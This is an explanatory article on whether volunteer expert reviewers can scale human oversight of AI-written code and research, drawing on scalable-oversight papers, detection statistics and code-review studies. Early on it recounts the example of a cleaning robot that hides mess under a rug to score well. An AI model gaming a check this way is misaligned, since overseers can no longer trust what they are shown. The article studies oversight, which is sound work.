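# Can distributed volunteer expert review scale oversight of AI outputs?

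## What volunteer expert review is, and the argument that it could scale

In volunteer expert review, many qualified people check technical work by choice, without being employed to do it. Open-source software, scholarly peer review and Wikipedia all depend on some form of it. AI systems now write code, proofs and papers faster than the people responsible can read them, and one proposed remedy is to divide the reading among many such volunteers.

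One patch, or proposed change to a program, illustrates the difficulty. A user of the programming language OCaml wanted to debug programs on a Mac, which the compiler did not properly support, and had AI write the missing part. The user reported in the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* that they had not written a single line. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of the code over several days, an OpenAI model reviewed it, and Claude dealt with the problems the reviewing model raised. The user steered the two models, read the result, saw the tests pass and offered the patch to OCaml's maintainers, who decide what enters the project.

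The user had checked the patch up to a point but, by the same account, could follow the code and not have written it. A developer working on a similar version said that the patch looked largely like a copy of work done for a related compiler, and that merging such a large change would take time. The user then had an AI compare the two sets of code, and it found substantial differences, which someone else would again have to verify. On the forum of ITK, an open-source toolkit for image analysis, a developer wrote in the thread *AI generated pull requests overwhelming, hard to review carefully* that a patch of AI output submitted unread mostly amounts to a request for changes plus "please check whether they are correct".

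### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people keep judging AI work correctly as its volume and difficulty grow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, focuses on overseers' lack of time. In its example, trainers would like to reward an office-cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. They can't spend that long on every training example, so they rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug then scores well.

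*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. However long overseers spent reading an answer, they could still approve a wrong one because the task was too difficult for them to judge.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Most research on scalable oversight has instead studied how AI can help the overseer. In debate, for example, two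 models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes a Google DeepMind project that gives human raters an AI fact-checking assistant.

Volunteer expert review adds reviewers, which directly addresses a shortage of reading time. It only partly addresses the difficulty of judging the work. A larger pool is more likely to include someone who knows an obscure subject, but recruiting more experts will not help if no living expert could judge the work.

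### Where the boundaries lie

Paid crowd labelling also spreads judgment over many people, but it does not require them to be experts. It suits simple jobs such as basic image labelling. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), it reaches its limit when a task needs domain knowledge, because non-specialists cannot reliably judge, for example, whether a piece of health advice is clinically appropriate. OpenAssistant, a project to collect public training data for chatbots, is a borderline case. More than 13,000 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, which involved writing, labelling and ranking prompts and replies, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). Most of this work needs no special qualification, so it is closer to unpaid crowd labelling than to expert review.

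An employed reviewer has the necessary competence but reads what the employer assigns. Open-source projects often mix employed and voluntary work, sometimes by the same person. The OCaml contributor believed that a company, Tarides, maintained the code. An engineer there who read the patch during working hours would be an employed reviewer, but would be a volunteer when reading a stranger's patch in their free time. The distinction matters for capacity because a firm can pay for more working hours, but nobody can require volunteers to give more of their time.

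Bug bounties pay outsiders for each valid security flaw they report. Reporters choose to take part and are not employed to do it, but the money gives them a reason to send in as many reports as they can. The data-transfer program curl ended its bounty in January 2026. According to *curl security moves again* (2026), it resumed taking reports on HackerOne on 1 March, without a reward. Someone who reports a flaw there now counts as a volunteer, even if they hope that being credited will help their career.

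Ordinary user feedback covers symptoms, such as a crash, a thumbs-down or a complaint. The OCaml contributor went further by reading the code and judging it clean, but described themself as a power user and not a compiler developer by trade. Their report that the debugger worked is useful feedback, but judging whether the change is right for the compiler takes people who know compilers. In an odder case on a Haskell mailing list, *LLM-generated code review as a service*, sjakobi volunteers to post reviews of compiler changes, but an AI writes the reviews and sjakobi would not check each finding.

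### Three jobs for a reviewer

People use the word "review" for at least three jobs, and volunteers might be good at one and bad at another.

Finding flaws is the easiest task to divide among volunteers. A reviewer who reads ten lines of a patch and spots a real error has helped, whatever the other reviewers do. If the reviewer finds nothing, we learn little, because the patch may be sound or the reviewer may have missed something.

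Certifying that an item is sound requires more, because someone has to read all of it, understand each part well enough to judge it, and take responsibility for the verdict. Maintainers do this when they accept a patch. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes the use of AI to help maintain modules in CPAN, the software archive of the Perl language. The project's written policy still required a human maintainer to review every proposed change before it was accepted. Under such a rule, the amount of reading grows in proportion to the number of patches.

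Estimating how often a system errs is a different task, because reviewers need to read only a sample. Suppose an AI system produced 10,000 patches, and reviewers read 100 of them closely, chosen at random, and find serious flaws in eight. The best estimate of the error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. A sample of 100 would give almost the same precision for a million patches. But at an 8% error rate, nearly 800 of the 9,900 unread patches would also be bad, and reviewers would not know which ones. The estimate also depends on the detection rate, the chance that a reviewer who reads an item finds a given flaw in it. If each bad patch has one flaw and reviewers notice only half of the flaws, the true error rate is nearer 16%.

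Experts can help estimate how often a model is wrong even when none of them could judge a whole item. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", judgments that a particular answer is wrong, which a narrow specialist can often give without knowing which answer is right. If each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, the expert will never rule out a correct answer from the model and will rule out an incorrect one a third of the time. So if experts rule out the model's answer on 10% of the questions, the model is wrong on about 30%.

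Sampling can also test the overseers. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which an independent party samples pieces of a laboratory's research and asks the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If they cannot explain a piece, its development stops until they can. These audits measure how well people understand the work, but not how many errors it contains.

### Earlier versions of the idea

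In the late 2010s the research organisation Ought ran small experiments on factored cognition, in which people broke a hard question into smaller ones and gave each to someone who saw only that piece. In April 2019 a contributor to an online forum proposed doing the same on a site modelled on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The proposer estimated that the site would need between 600 and 36,000 users to answer a hard question within three hours at any time of day, but warned that the estimate was sloppy.

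A reader objected that real research questions may be hard to divide. Some questions in theoretical physics take six years of training to understand, and dividing one might be as hard as answering it. The proposer replied that academics already divide such problems when they give parts of them to graduate students, but conceded that much could be lost in splitting one large question into many short ones.

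Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, agreed that larger experiments would eventually be necessary. Ought had so far worked with a few people who knew the research background, and it next planned to run more and longer experiments with contractors instead of volunteers. A public platform remained a possibility for later. In the experiment that Ought (2020) reported the following January, each participant judged one step of an argument about a film review without seeing the other steps.

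Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal, known as sandwiching, brings in experts only at the end, to judge the results. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give sound health advice, and clinicians could then grade the outcome. The non-experts stand in for humanity, which may one day face systems that nobody can check directly.

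Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching trial in 2022. They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers, and they hired their ten participants through a data-labelling company. Sandwiching uses experts to measure how well overseers perform, but the overseers must eventually manage without them. Volunteer expert review relies on experts for the oversight itself, and neither Ought's experiments nor this trial tested a large group of unpaid experts.

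### The argument

The case for volunteer expert review leans on a saying from open-source software, that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. As an argument about AI output it needs five premises:

1. More qualified reviewers find more of the flaws in an item.
2. Enough qualified people volunteer, and enough of them stay.
3. Each item reaches someone competent to judge it.
4. The process separates true reports from false ones and withstands gaming, the use of its rules to gain something other than correct review.
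5. Review capacity, the hours of competent review available in a given period, can grow with AI output.

If all five premises hold, volunteers can keep finding and correcting the flaws in AI work as the amount of it grows. Any one premise could fail while the other four held, and the damage would depend on which one failed.

Suppose ten people read the same patch and find only the two easy errors that any one of them would have found alone. Volunteers would still be useful, because ten people could read ten different patches. But adding more readers would not uncover the subtle errors, so a project would gain more from training its reviewers than from recruiting others.

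If volunteers came but did not stay, the method would work only in bursts. A public appeal might draw enough mathematicians to check one important proof, but then the queue would grow again and a few regulars would be left to handle it. Retention is the share of volunteers active in one period who are still active in the next. At 80% retention a year, about a third of the original group remains after five years, and the replacements for those who left have to learn the work from the beginning.

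Poor matching of reviewers to items would be harder to notice. Fifty people might read a famous program while nobody reads an obscure library it depends on, or someone who knows only web design might approve a compiler patch. Coverage, the share of items that at least one competent reviewer reads, would then stay low however many people signed up. Certification would suffer most, because an approval from an unqualified reader looks like any other. Estimates of error rates might still be reliable, since the organisers need competent readers only for a sample and can look for them one at a time.

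False reports use up the time of the people who receive them, because someone has to triage each report, deciding whether it is true and important enough to act on. If triage takes half an hour per report, a maintainer who receives 100 reports, five of them true, spends 50 hours to get five corrections. Recruiting more reporters of the same quality only lengthens the queue. Gaming can do harm even without a queue, for instance when an author approves their own work from a second account.

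If AI output doubles every year while review hours rise by a fifth, the share that reviewers can read shrinks by 40% a year, and a project that reads everything today will read about 8% after five years. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal, with people approving work they have not really read, when submitters can easily expand their output, review capacity is limited and slow to grow, and the blame for errors falls on the reviewers or on the organisations that deploy the work. A project could avoid this by limiting what it accepts, or by reviewing a sample instead of certifying every item.

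## How the chance of finding a flaw grows with the number of reviewers

Whether more reviewers find more flaws is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the detection rate for a given flaw, so that a reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p. If reviewers work independently, meaning that one reviewer's success or failure does not change another's chances, then n reviewers all miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

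1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, one reviewer finds the flaw 30% of the time, two reviewers 51%, five 83% and ten 97%. Each further reviewer cuts the remaining chance of a miss by 30%, so the second adds 21 percentage points and the tenth only about one.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to eleven studies in which users or specialists looked for problems in an interface. They let both p and the total number of problems vary from study to study, and most of the fits were very good. The average p was about 0.31, but it varied with expertise. For one telephone banking system, p was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. By the formula, eleven non-specialists would find about the same share of their group's total as three people from the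 most expert group, but they would probably find fewer problems, because the non-specialists' fitted curve levels off at 12 problems and the most expert group's at 16.

### Easy flaws and hard ones

Using a single average p gives the wrong answer when some flaws are much easier to see than others. Suppose 60% of the flaws in an item have p = 0.5 and 40% have p = 0.02. The average is 0.308, almost the same as in the usability studies. The table compares the share of flaws reviewers would find in this item with the share they would find if every flaw had the average p.

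| Reviewers | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | All flaws found | If every flaw had p = 0.308 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% | 47% | 52% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 62% | 84% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 18% | 67% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 64% | 85% | nearly 100% |

Ten reviewers find almost every easy flaw. The flaws that remain are mostly hard, and each additional reviewer has a 1 in 50 chance of finding any given one. Finding 95% of all the flaws would take 103 reviewers.

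Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to spot than others, but thought one curve could still describe them all. They modelled detections as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a steady rate, and the sum of two independent Poisson processes is another. This holds for the total number of detections, including repeats, but not for the number of different flaws, because detections of the easy ones are soon all repeats. In their test of an office software package, 15 users ran into 145 problems, 76 of which were found by just one user each. The fitted formula gave a total of 166, but with so many problems seen only once, the real total may well have been higher.

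In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved that two applications of the same method miss more flaws than independence would imply whenever some flaws are harder to find than others. The gap equals the variance, across flaws, of the chance of a miss. In the example above, a single reviewer misses 69.2% of the flaws. If misses were independent, two reviewers would miss 47.9% (69.2% squared), but they actually miss 53.4%.

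The gap arises because a flaw that the first reviewer misses is more likely to be a hard one. The chance that it is hard rises from 40% to 57%, and the second reviewer's chance of finding it drops from 31% to 23%, even if the two never speak to each other.

### Shared blind spots

In the example, every reviewer had some chance of finding every flaw. But if nobody in a group knows the fact that reveals a flaw, p is zero for all of them, and a thousand such reviewers are no more likely to find it than one. The problem is usually less extreme, but people with similar training, habits or tools tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw, so each extra reviewer helps less than they would if reviewers' chances of finding a flaw were independent.

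In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested how often people who work separately make errors in the same places. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed in about 126 cases. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

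Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong once the computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The students had studied subjects from astronomy to management science, but the shared faults turned up at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Although these people were writing code rather than reviewing it, a reviewer with the same misunderstanding of the geometry would have approved the faulty code.

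Reviewers' varied backgrounds matter to the extent that they change which flaws each reviewer finds hard to spot. Littlewood and colleagues had data from an experiment on railway signalling software that shows how large the benefit can be. Twenty-seven students had learned to check code by reading it and 36 to test it by running it, and each looked for eight planted errors in each of two programs. One error was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another was missed by 78% of the checkers but only 19% of the testers.

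From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would both miss 24.4% of the errors, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. Replacing one of two checkers with a tester improved the result even though the checkers were the better group. The mixed pair missed slightly fewer errors than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent, because errors that were hard for one group were often easy for the other. The study used sixteen planted errors and student subjects, so the exact figures don't carry over to other projects, but the general result doesn't depend on them. If two methods do equally well when applied twice, using one of each is better than using either twice, unless exactly the same flaws are hard for both.

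Volunteers from very different backgrounds may still review with the same AI tool. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Willison (2026) quotes another developer on that list, Willy Tarreau, who reports that duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrive daily. Duplicates waste the recipients' time, and overlap between reviewers also reduces the number of distinct flaws found. Two reviewers who find a and b flaws, c of them in common, find a + b − c between them. If a and b stay the same, each additional flaw that both find means one more that both miss.

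Switching to a different model helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make similar errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested classifiers that use a model's internal activity to evaluate claims. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between these classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26.

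### Estimating what everyone missed

When reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists of flaws can help estimate how many they missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

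Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the same estimate for misprints. If a text contains M misprints and two proofreaders independently notice each one with probabilities p and q, then on average the first notices Mp, the second notices Mq, and both notice Mpq. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives M.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws in a patch, reviewer B finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 flaws, because B found a third of A's flaws, and if B also found a third of all flaws, there are 30. Together they have found 18 (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain. The estimate is very rough with counts this small. It would be 24 if they had shared 5 flaws and 40 if they had shared 3.

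Polya called independence "an essential assumption". Shared blind spots violate it and make the estimate too low. If the patch also contains ten flaws that neither reviewer can see, the counts are still 12, 10 and 4, so the estimate is still 30 when the true number is 40.

Flaws that are merely hard to see have a similar effect. If an item has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, two reviewers with the detection rates used earlier would find 30.8 flaws each on average. They would have 15.0 in common, nearly all of them easy, which gives an estimate of 63 flaws in total. The reviewers would think they had found about three-quarters of the flaws when they had found fewer than half. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a wiki page from the volunteer proofreading project Distributed Proofreaders, warns of the same bias in Polya's formula.

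*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested such estimates on requirements documents with known defects. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects, and six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had read it separately. The researchers combined these readers' results into every possible smaller team and compared each team's estimate with the actual number of defects.

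Most estimates were too low, and none of the methods was reliable with fewer than four readers. The method that Briand and colleagues recommend allows for some flaws being easier to see than others, but with three readers its median estimate was 27% below the true number of flaws. Other methods that allow for this came closer on average but were occasionally far off, and one estimate with three readers was fifteen times the true number. Volunteer review would struggle to supply four readers, since many patches get one careful reader at best.

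The estimate can also be too high. If reviewer A looks only for security holes and reviewer B only for numerical errors, they will share few finds however thorough they are, and the formula will overestimate the number of remaining flaws. False reports also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a parallel in ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals. These add to the count but never turn up a second time, so the population looks larger than it is.

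Both cautions apply to a recent test in which Echo, a security vendor, had three AI models search the same open-source code (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two and one by all three. If the models found equal numbers, each found about 48 and each pair shared about 8, which suggests a total of nearly 300 flaws. The true number would be lower if some of the 100 single finds are false or if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, and higher if there are flaws that none of the three can detect.

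A project using this method has to collect each reviewer's findings separately. On a public bug tracker, people who see that a flaw is already listed usually won't report it again, so the record doesn't show how many reviewers found it.

### What a newcomer adds

The formulas so far count each reviewer once, but a volunteer can keep searching the same program for months. A project may have to choose between encouraging its regular reviewers and finding new ones. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied this choice in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, using reward records from 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne.

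Their model follows one researcher through a series of finds. After each find, the chance of another is a constant fraction β, smaller than one, of the previous chance. With β = 0.5 the chances run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Rewards can grow in the meantime, because later bugs are often harder to find and pay more. If P_k is the chance of reaching the k-th find and R_k the total reward by then, the expected payoff is

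U_k = P_k × R_k

Whether it pays to go on depends on whether rewards rise faster than the chances fall.

For a researcher who stayed with one programme, rewards did not rise fast enough to offset the falling chance of another find. The chance of a k-th find fell as k^−1.85 and the total reward rose as k^1.40, so the expected payoff fell as k^−0.45. By the tenth find, the chance was about 1.4% of what it had been for the first, and the total reward was 25 times as large, leaving the expected payoff at about a third of its original value. Across all programmes together, the chance fell much more slowly, as k^−1.05, while the reward rose as k^1.24. The expected payoff therefore grew slightly, as k^0.19, so a researcher did better by moving between programmes than by continuing to search one.

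These curves don't quite fit the model. A constant β lowers the chance by the same proportion with each find, but k^−1.85 drops by 72% from the first find to the second and by only 18% from the ninth to the tenth. Both still show sharply falling returns for anyone who stays.

Maillart and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in researchers' skills and ways of thinking. In their account, once a researcher has found the bugs that suit their particular combination of the two, further bugs become much harder to find, but someone with a different combination can start afresh. This fits what Littlewood and colleagues found about mixed pairs. But the bounty records don't include hours worked, so they can't be used to distinguish people who ran out of ideas from people who left for easier money elsewhere. Some clearly did leave, because in the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues'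 analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

The study's most encouraging result is that the number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of enrolled researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. This compares different programmes, not one programme before and after it recruited more people, so it doesn't contradict the diminishing returns described above. A large, well-known company with a lot of code will attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. Doubling the number of people who read one patch would not double the number of flaws they find in it.

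Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well. They also suggest drawing researchers' attention to major changes in the software, where there are new bugs to find. The payoff figures don't apply to unpaid reviewers, but the falling chance of finding another bug may well apply. The model leaves out the cost of training newcomers.

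### Finding a flaw and showing that an item is sound

How much we learn when reviewers find nothing depends on p, the chance that a single reviewer would find the error if it exists. Suppose a proof has a 50% chance of containing one serious error, and five independent reviewers find nothing. If the error would be easy to find (p = 0.5), the chance that it exists falls to 3%. If it would be hard to find (p = 0.02), the chance falls only to 47%, even though the five reports are the same.

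Reviewers can find most of an item's flaws on average and still be unlikely to find all of them. If an item has six easy flaws and four hard ones, found at the same rates as before, fifty reviewers find 85% of them on average but have only a 16% chance of finding all ten.

Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen AI models multiple-choice questions about the law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The detection formula counts a flaw as found as soon as one reviewer sees it, but if a project then decides by vote, the others can outvote the one reviewer who was right.

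Flaws also differ in how much harm they do. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be good at finding faults and still do little for reliability if the faults it finds rarely cause a failure. We learn little about how safe a program is to use from a report that volunteers corrected forty errors in it, unless we also know how likely they were to notice the serious ones.

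## What studies of code review show

The programmer Eric Raymond coined the saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" to explain how a loose crowd of volunteers had built something as reliable as the Linux kernel. He named it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he proposed a more formal version, that with enough beta-testers and co-developers, people would quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix would be "obvious to someone".

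The longer wording covers more than reading code. A beta-tester runs an unfinished version of a program and reports what breaks, often without looking at the source. Raymond expected more users to find more bugs because each one stresses the program in a different way, and he expected co-developers to do better still because each analyses a problem differently. He granted that extra people don't make the hardest bug simpler. They only make it more likely that someone has the right background for it. Littlewood and colleagues measured this benefit when they paired checkers with testers.

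Raymond first wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and said that finding it was the bigger challenge. Raymond thought both steps usually happened fast. He also thought people rarely wasted effort on the same bug, because fixes went out so quickly. But duplicate reports now reach the kernel's security list every day.

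Raymond's main evidence was that Linux worked. If the law were false, he argued, a system that complex, with that many people changing it, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This is fair evidence that volunteers deal with bugs that crash the system. It is much weaker evidence about flaws that cause ordinary users no trouble. These include many security flaws, or vulnerabilities, because the program behaves normally until an attacker sends it input that no honest user would send.

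### Files that many people worked on

Vulnerabilities are rare, but public databases record them, so researchers have often used them to test the law. In his dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely (2011) compared source files in the Linux kernel, the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. For each file, he counted the developers who had changed it in the 16 to 24 months before a release, then checked whether the project later had to patch a vulnerability in it.

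| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers, vulnerable files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers, other files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average changes, vulnerable files | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Average changes, other files | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

In all three projects, more developers had worked on the vulnerable files than on the others. Of the Linux files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, against 2.9% of the rest, a ratio of about 15. *How many eyeballs does a bug need?* (Datta, Sarkar and colleagues, 2014) gives the usually quoted ratio of 16. Meneely's totals imply that only about 2.5% of the other files were vulnerable, which would make the ratio 18. Whichever ratio is right, few files had nine or more developers. They included only 9.5% of the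 vulnerable files, which works out to about 27 vulnerable files among 61.

A 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, is more relevant here because it counted the people who reviewed each file, whereas Meneely counted the people who changed it. The study covered 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 changes to the code and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of vulnerability fixes.

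Because risky files attract more reviewers, a link between more reviewers and more vulnerabilities doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm. Suppose a difficult file has a 20% chance of containing a vulnerability before review and a simple one has a 2% chance. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it, and the project assigns four reviewers to the difficult file and one to the simple file. After review, the difficult file would still have a 4.8% chance of being vulnerable, more than three times the simple file's 1.4%, even though every reviewer made the code safer.

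The table has signs of this. Vulnerable Linux files had 2.3 times as many developers as the others but 3.6 times as many changes. Each change can introduce a flaw, and often brings a new developer to the file. The Chromium researchers allowed for file size, but files differ in other ways too. A short file that decodes images from unknown websites is riskier than a long one that draws menus, so a sensible project would ask more people to look at the short one.

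The correlation could also arise because the law is true. Researchers can count only the vulnerabilities that someone has found, which is why Meneely called the remaining files "neutral" rather than safe. Suppose two files have two vulnerabilities each, and anyone who examines a file has a 10% chance of finding each one. If three people examine the first file, there is a 47% chance that they find at least one. If twelve people examine the second, the chance is 92%. The second file is more likely to be recorded as vulnerable only because more people searched it. Meneely counted developers before the release and vulnerabilities after it, so this explanation requires that files with many developers before the release keep attracting more attention afterward, which they probably do.

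The Chromium result about experience is harder to dismiss. If a project sends its security specialists to the most dangerous code, the files they review should look worse than average, but in Chromium they looked better. This is still a correlation, and it may arise, for instance, because reviewers who have worked on vulnerability fixes tend to review files whose worst flaws the project has already removed.

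Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Linus's Law*, counted flaws with static analysis tools, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it, so the count doesn't depend on how many people looked. In seven popular Java projects, files with more developers had more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, the researchers found no correlation between flaws and the number of forks (copies that other people make to work on). They concluded that they had no evidence for Linus's Law. But the tools flag much that is harmless and miss errors that only someone who understands the program's purpose would notice, which are the errors a project most needs human reviewers to find.

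### Evidence that more people help

Datta and colleagues treated the law as a claim about speed and asked whether developers who were better connected to their peers resolved bugs sooner. They studied 1,016 Android bugs owned by 73 developers, counting two developers as connected if they were responsible for similar bugs. The average resolution time was 69 days, and each additional connection was associated with a time about 3.3 days shorter.

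Developers who linked otherwise unconnected colleagues took longer to resolve their bugs. This result is weak, since the estimated effect is less than twice its standard error, and the model explains only 17% of the variation between developers. Datta and colleagues also left out bugs that took more than a year to resolve and bugs on which only one developer had commented. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of how people work together, but it removes the neglected bugs, which would be the best test of whether every bug becomes easy to resolve when enough people look at it.

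Other researchers have compared popular and less popular projects from the same organisation. Google's popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its less popular ones. Google is unlikely to hold its best-known software to a lower standard, so the extra fixes suggest that a larger audience finds more bugs. They could also mean that popular programs change faster and so have more bugs to fix.

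Better evidence comes from projects that record who found each flaw. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium since 2008 and 6,066 about Firefox since 2012. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. They also found different types of vulnerability than the companies' own security teams did, as we would expect from Raymond's argument about varied users. The outsiders could earn bounties, so we can't assume that unpaid reviewers would search as hard.

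The same records show that few vulnerabilities were found more than once. In Chromium's stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, 1,297 outsiders reported vulnerabilities, but only 8.6% of the vulnerabilities had more than one finder. In Firefox, with 413 outsiders, the figure was 9.3%. This is partly because developers fixed the flaws after an average of 81 days in Chromium and 74 in Firefox, and nobody could rediscover them after that. Even so, second finders were so rare that many of the flaws would probably have stayed in the code longer without the first. Atefi and colleagues also warn that the types of flaw outsiders reported differed from the types attackers exploited.

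### Experiments with known flaws

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers know which flaws the code contains and everyone reviews the same code. In 2013, a research team hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a field such as a search box. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send requests the visitor didn't intend.

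None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. That would not be surprising even if they were fairly good, since a reviewer with a 60% chance of finding each flaw would find all seven only 3% of the time. If such reviewers worked independently and the flaws were equally hard to find, any five of them together would have a 93% chance of finding all seven. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that a group can make up for what its members miss, but it counts against relying on any one reviewer to certify that a program is safe.

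More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. This seems to conflict with the Chromium study, where experience with vulnerability fixes was associated with fewer vulnerable files. Both findings may hold if years of programming matter less than practice with the particular kind of flaw. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect because it included only 30 people.

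Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. A project that recruits the developers who find the most real vulnerabilities will therefore have more false alarms to triage.

Later experiments tested whether reviewers do better when they know what to look for. In one, 146 developers reviewed code that accepted input from users without checking it properly, a common and well-understood mistake. They found the mistake more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that there was a vulnerability, and a significant share found it on a second look. No group looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the code twice. Sixty participants, about two in five, never found the flaw.

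That warning revealed that the code contained a flaw, which a reviewer of new code can't know. In a follow-up experiment with 150 participants, the researchers instead asked some reviewers to focus on security, which any project could do. Those reviewers were about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability as those who weren't asked. Giving them a security checklist as well made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code.

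Asking reviewers to focus on security can improve detection more than adding many reviewers. If the request raised each reviewer's chance of finding a flaw from 5% to 40%, one reviewer who received it would be about as likely to find the flaw as ten who did not. A project should therefore decide what its current volunteers should look for before recruiting more. It could also ask different people to look for different things, so that their work overlaps less.

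People wrote the code in all these experiments. AI-written code may have errors in different places, so the detection rates might not apply to it. The effect of telling reviewers what to look for seems more likely to apply, because it depends more on the reviewer's attention than on who wrote the code.

### Code that anyone may read

The experiments ensured that each participant examined the code, which open-source projects can't do. Anyone may read a published program, but no record shows how many people have read it carefully.

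Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became the standard example. OpenSSL protected the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. One of its features let a computer check that its connection to a server was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request included the message's length, and the code used that number without checking it. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys.

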